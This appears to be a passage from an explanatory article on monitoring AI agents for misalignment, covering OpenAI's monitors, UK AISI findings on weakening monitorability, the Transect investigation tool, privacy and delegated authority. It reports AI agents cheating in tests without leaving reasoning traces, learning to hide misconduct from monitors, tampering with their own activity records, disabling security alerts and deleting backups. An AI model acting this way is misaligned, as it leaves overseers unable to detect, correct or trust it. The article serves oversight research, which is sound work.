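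*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI monitoring system analysed tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate tests, raised moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, and none raised an alert at the highest level. A small team can review that many, about seven a day. A 1% false alarm rate on 20 million runs would have produced 200,000 false alarms. The low number of alerts might mean that serious misconduct was very rare or that the monitor missed some of it, and we can't tell which from the alerts alone.

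In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If a failure happens once in 10,000 independent runs, someone would have to observe about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 60,000 if the monitor catches only half of such failures. OpenAI adds that its internal traffic reflects how its researchers work, so its findings there may not hold elsewhere. For example, a monitor with a good record on code might do much worse on a charity's donor files.

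### When reasoning reveals less

OpenAI's AI reviewer reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes to itself as it works. This helps only as long as the reasoning reflects what the agent is doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks this and other properties that monitors rely on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it doing something undesirable. They concluded on 2 December, from the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

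AISI had warned of this in a May report, for which it interviewed 25 experts and examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal workings, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. Developers can lose these sources separately, so if one declines, an overseer may still be able to use the others.

Figures from July suggest how large the problem with reasoning may already be. *The purchasable half*, by scenarica, reports that the institute put five frontier models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated in some. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace in 87% of the runs in which it cheated, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had little chance of catching those. The institute evidently recognised the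 cheating by other means, so a monitor that also examined the models' actions might have done better. Cheating in a test is a fairly narrow kind of misconduct, and the rates for other kinds could be higher or lower.

OpenAI has reported a similar decline in the monitorability of its own model, GPT-6 Astra, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company as taking the decline "very seriously". OpenAI expects that if future models showed similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that its present systems could detect many kinds of misconduct. This admission is more credible because a developer has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. OpenAI is looking into alternatives that rely less on written reasoning, including methods based on a model's internal activity.

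If training reduces a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it. OpenAI has observed this, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off a monitor, and keeps the example in the training data. This preserves the reasoning as evidence of misconduct, but if the misconduct earned a reward, training may continue to encourage it until the developers correct the task or the scoring.

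Losing readable reasoning would matter less for the storage plan than for a plan made up of ordinary-looking steps, where a stated purpose may be the only early sign of harm. In the storage plan, a failed copy followed by a deletion is visible in the agent's actions, whatever it writes. The reasoning would still help afterwards in deciding whether the agent had overlooked the error message or ignored it.

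### Making a long run readable

Working out what happened after an incident can mean reviewing enormous records. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's review of recent incidents involves 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than $500,000 a day.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, present a free tool from the institute that makes one long run easier to follow. It works on finished runs, so it is an aid to investigation and cannot stop an agent. The process is roughly this:

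1. Transect numbers each output of the main agent, so that every event has a place on one timeline.
2. Simple programs extract recorded facts, such as messages from people, the launch of sub-agents (agents to which the main one delegates work), and points where the agent's context was shortened.
3. Language models label what the agent was doing at each point, choosing from categories that the evaluators have defined beforehand.
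4. Transect puts all of this into a report, in which a reader can follow any label back to the original text.

An analyst who asks a language model what happened may eventually get the answer she expected if she can keep changing the question, the model or the definitions. The fixed categories guard against this, and Transect records the analyst's choices so that others can check them.

The researchers tried Transect on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent produced 580 outputs and launched 79 sub-agents. Together they generated about 13 million tokens (words or parts of words), 89% of them from the sub-agents. The timeline showed that the agent spent a long time at the start sorting out permissions. Much later, it went through repeated rounds of writing and self-review, which used about three-quarters of the tokens. Transect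 labelled only 2 of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. A separate check could not confirm 18 of the agent's 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 in a paper that people had written on the same question. The agent didn't necessarily invent the unconfirmed references, but a reviewer could start by checking them.

The labels should be treated with caution. Pilditch and colleagues had the same model label every output five times, and it gave the same research label each time for 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but they could still be wrong, since a model can repeat a mistake. Each output also gets only one label, so Transect may miss a hypothesis that the agent formed while doing something else. Sub-agents are even harder to follow. In 558 of the 922 recorded cases where one part of the system opened a file that another had written, the purpose remained unclear.

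A timeline like this would help to settle whether the charity's agent still had the copying error in its context when it deleted the backups. If the agent shortened its context between the two events, it may have lost the error message. The fault would then lie more in how the system handles its memory than in a decision to ignore a warning.

Reconstructing what an agent did also depends on records the agent could not alter. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own activity records. Developers should therefore keep the main record where the agent has no write permission.

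### Privacy

Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the people it works for. The trajectory of the charity's agent could include donors' addresses, staff emails and everything the manager asked for. Snowflake's detector checks for misuse by users, so an alarm may cast suspicion on an employee who was only testing the company's defences.

Snowflake reduces this risk by replacing identities with aliases and removing sensitive details before a language model reads the session. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the session fails and the model receives none of it. Authorised reviewers can recover the identities when needed. They must give a reason for each decision, and nobody can later erase it. The company also treats an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as a finding about a person.

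But removing details may also remove the evidence that would clear an innocent user. Snowflake's reviewers needed the original requests and evidence of authorisation to establish that 561 sessions were legitimate. A sensible compromise is to let the automated monitor work with redacted text and give a person the missing context only after an alarm. Each false alarm then reduces a user's privacy as well as taking up a reviewer's time. At Snowflake's rate, reviewers would look closely at about 27 authorised sessions for each confirmed detection.

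OpenAI accepts weaker monitoring of outside customers partly for this reason. The external monitor covers tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Where it can intervene, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI also honors agreements to keep none of a customer's data, which can leave the monitor with less context. If it kept nothing from Monday, for example, it would have difficulty connecting that day's account-closure notice with Thursday's failed copy. Customers with such agreements could keep the record themselves and run their own monitor on it.

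### Who sets the boundary

A monitor can make little use of context without a standard to judge it by. Chetan Arora, the Monash University specialist, calls the point at which an agent exceeds the authority given to it the "delegated-autonomy boundary". He told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". Many organisations never write this boundary down, so their monitors compare what agents do with a vague idea of good behaviour.

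As in the Medicare case, the user's permission may not be enough. The charity's manager, the new provider and the agent's developer can each set limits. A monitor needs to have all of these limits and should apply the strictest when they conflict.

A user's instructions can also affect the monitoring itself. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The user presumably wanted fewer interruptions and didn't mean to turn off a safeguard. Permission to change the monitoring should come from whoever is responsible for it, and the software should enforce this rule so that it doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation.

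The manager could reduce false alarms by giving the monitor the plan she approved, including its conditions. The monitor could then treat copying to this provider as allowed and deleting a folder without a checked copy as not allowed. Similarly, Snowflake intends its next version to establish who owns the data, what the user authorised and what the agent actually changed before it escalates a case.

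This works less well when agents from different organisations deal with each other. If the charity's agent negotiates a price with a provider's agent, each organisation has only its own half of the record. Arora says good tools for monitoring such exchanges do not yet exist. The two organisations could agree beforehand to keep matching logs and share them after an incident, though each would then be giving some of its data to an outside organisation.

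*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI suggested the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, beginning with whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common benchmarks would include perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may help to show when a model has become more capable, but it doesn't measure how easily anyone can monitor the model, so the limits would depend heavily on the other evaluations.

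The proposal rightly requires the safeguard before the more powerful model. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in it, and cites the competitive disadvantage of having paused its own training while rivals continued. That is a fair reason for common rules, but a developer that failed the test would have to delay its next model, so someone other than the developer should do the measuring.
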